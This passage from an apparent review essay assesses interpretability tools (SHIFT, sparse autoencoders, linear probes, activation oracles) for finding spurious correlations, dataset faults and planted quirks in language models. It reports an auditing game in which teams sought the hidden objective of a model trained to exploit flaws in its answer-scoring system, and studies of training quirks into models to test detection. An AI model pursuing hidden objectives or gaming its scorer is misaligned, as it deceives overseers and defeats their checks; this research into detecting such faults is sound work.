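The original classifier had mostly learned to detect gender. SHIFT removed nearly all of that dependence without using any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, and retraining brought the classifier close to the ideal. SHIFT also clearly outperformed the concept-bottleneck baseline, which makes the classifier base its predictions on a set of named concepts.

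Marks has since acknowledged that a much simpler method, deleting gendered words from the biographies, also removes much of the bias, so the task was easier than he had thought. He is now less confident that SHIFT would work on a subtler correlation, but he still thinks it could be valuable when no data can separate the intended signal from the unintended one. For example, people may reward a model for telling them what they already believe, and in the training data this may look the same as telling them the truth. In that case there is no obvious list of words to delete. Another commenter doubts that the problem will arise often, because developers could put their effort into creating the missing data instead of into interpretability.

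*Sparse Feature Circuits* presents SHIFT as working even when nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance. But gender is easy to recognise as irrelevant to a profession, much like the snow behind the wolves. Marks now says he is unsure whether interpretability helps to discover spurious correlations, and he credits SHIFT mainly with removing known ones.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried a similar fix with OpenAI's o1, a language model, in place of the person. For each of three shifted tasks, o1 ranked eight features by relevance from their descriptions. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another. Pruning probably lowered the score on the third task. The paper reports a rise of 0.077 but concludes that the task needs all eight features, which would make sense only if the score fell. Even the two clear gains were small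 compared with what the probes had lost under the shift, and removing irrelevant features can't make a relevant one respond to French.

### Discovering concepts that nobody named

*Position* (2025) argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, but accepts that they may be worse than baselines when the user already knows the concept. Probing requires a known concept, because someone has to label examples of it, whereas discovery produces the concept as its output. The paper argues that the negative results concern only tasks like probing, and it recommends autoencoders for discovery, for example to find what biases a model's output or which spurious correlations a medical model relies on. This resembles the distinction between known and unknown shortcuts in the blinded trial of image classifiers.

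The question-mark feature is a real example. Nobody on the DeepMind team had suspected that question marks separated the two collections, and Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand. They also point out that the features need not come from the model a developer wants to monitor, because the fault was in the data. A developer could use the features of a small public model to check a dataset before training a larger model.

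Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts more often ended with a space. A probe that relied on this difference would be useless on texts with the final character removed.

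Kantamneni and colleagues then reached the same conclusion without an autoencoder. They ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that its highest scores were mostly on punctuation. This baseline weakens the case for features, but they tried it only after they had learned from the feature what to look for. They also note that a linear probe combines everything it uses into one direction, so its top examples may show only the strongest cue, whereas a set of features can reveal several. For both of these faults, a tally of the characters most associated with each label would probably have been enough, but it would not reveal a difference in tone or subject that isn't tied to a single character or word.

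A third discovery was that some sentences in CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, were mislabelled. One feature seemed to respond to bad grammar but often disagreed with the labels, and many of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical. When Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the original labels. Logistic regression could also identify mislabelled sentences, but the single feature did considerably better on those where the vote contradicted the label. The two had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the feature must have done somewhat worse on correctly labelled ones. It would be more useful for finding label errors than for checking grammar.

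Researchers made these discoveries in the course of other work, and no second group searched the same data without features. An auditing game by Marks and other colleagues came closer to a real test. Teams had to find the hidden objective of a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Some teams succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other tools. However, Marks says that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was a good baseline.

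### Models with planted quirks

Tests like the auditing game need a model with a known fault, so researchers usually plant one with extra training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues found in *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026) that how the fault is planted strongly affects whether interpretability methods can find it. They made 61 models from two small language models of about a billion parameters each. Every model had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

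The researchers trained each quirk into models in seven ways. Some models learned from example conversations, some from invented documents such as news articles, and some through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. For one version, they added the quirk to the preference data from the model's original training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. They also trained 96 "student" models to imitate the outputs of models that already had a quirk. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that most versions showed it about equally often, because a stronger quirk would be easier to find.

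The most informative results come from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, the oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in students of such models. For students of models trained with DPO, the rate was only 5.6%. The version with the quirk in its original preference data was usually among the hardest to interpret, with an average rate of 10.8%. Diluting the training data with unrelated text had no consistent effect. It made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier to find in two, and made little difference in the other four.

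Szablewski and colleagues' baseline was a language model that read only the models' ordinary answers to unrelated prompts. It rarely came close to identifying the quirk, so the oracles did add information. But the quirks appeared readily when someone raised the right subject, so a baseline that asked about many subjects, including food and the military, would have been harder to beat. The oracles and other methods also did better when they could compare a model with an earlier version without the quirk, which an auditor of a real model may not have.

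These percentages exclude sparse autoencoders, which Szablewski and colleagues also tried but left out of the main results after finding "little valid signal". This is another negative result on a discovery task, where *Position* expects autoencoders to do well, but results from models this small, with such trivial quirks, may not hold for larger ones. The dependence on training method is also a problem for the favourable evidence. The auditing game used a single model with a planted objective, and the teams might have found the same objective much harder to detect if the model had acquired it in another way.
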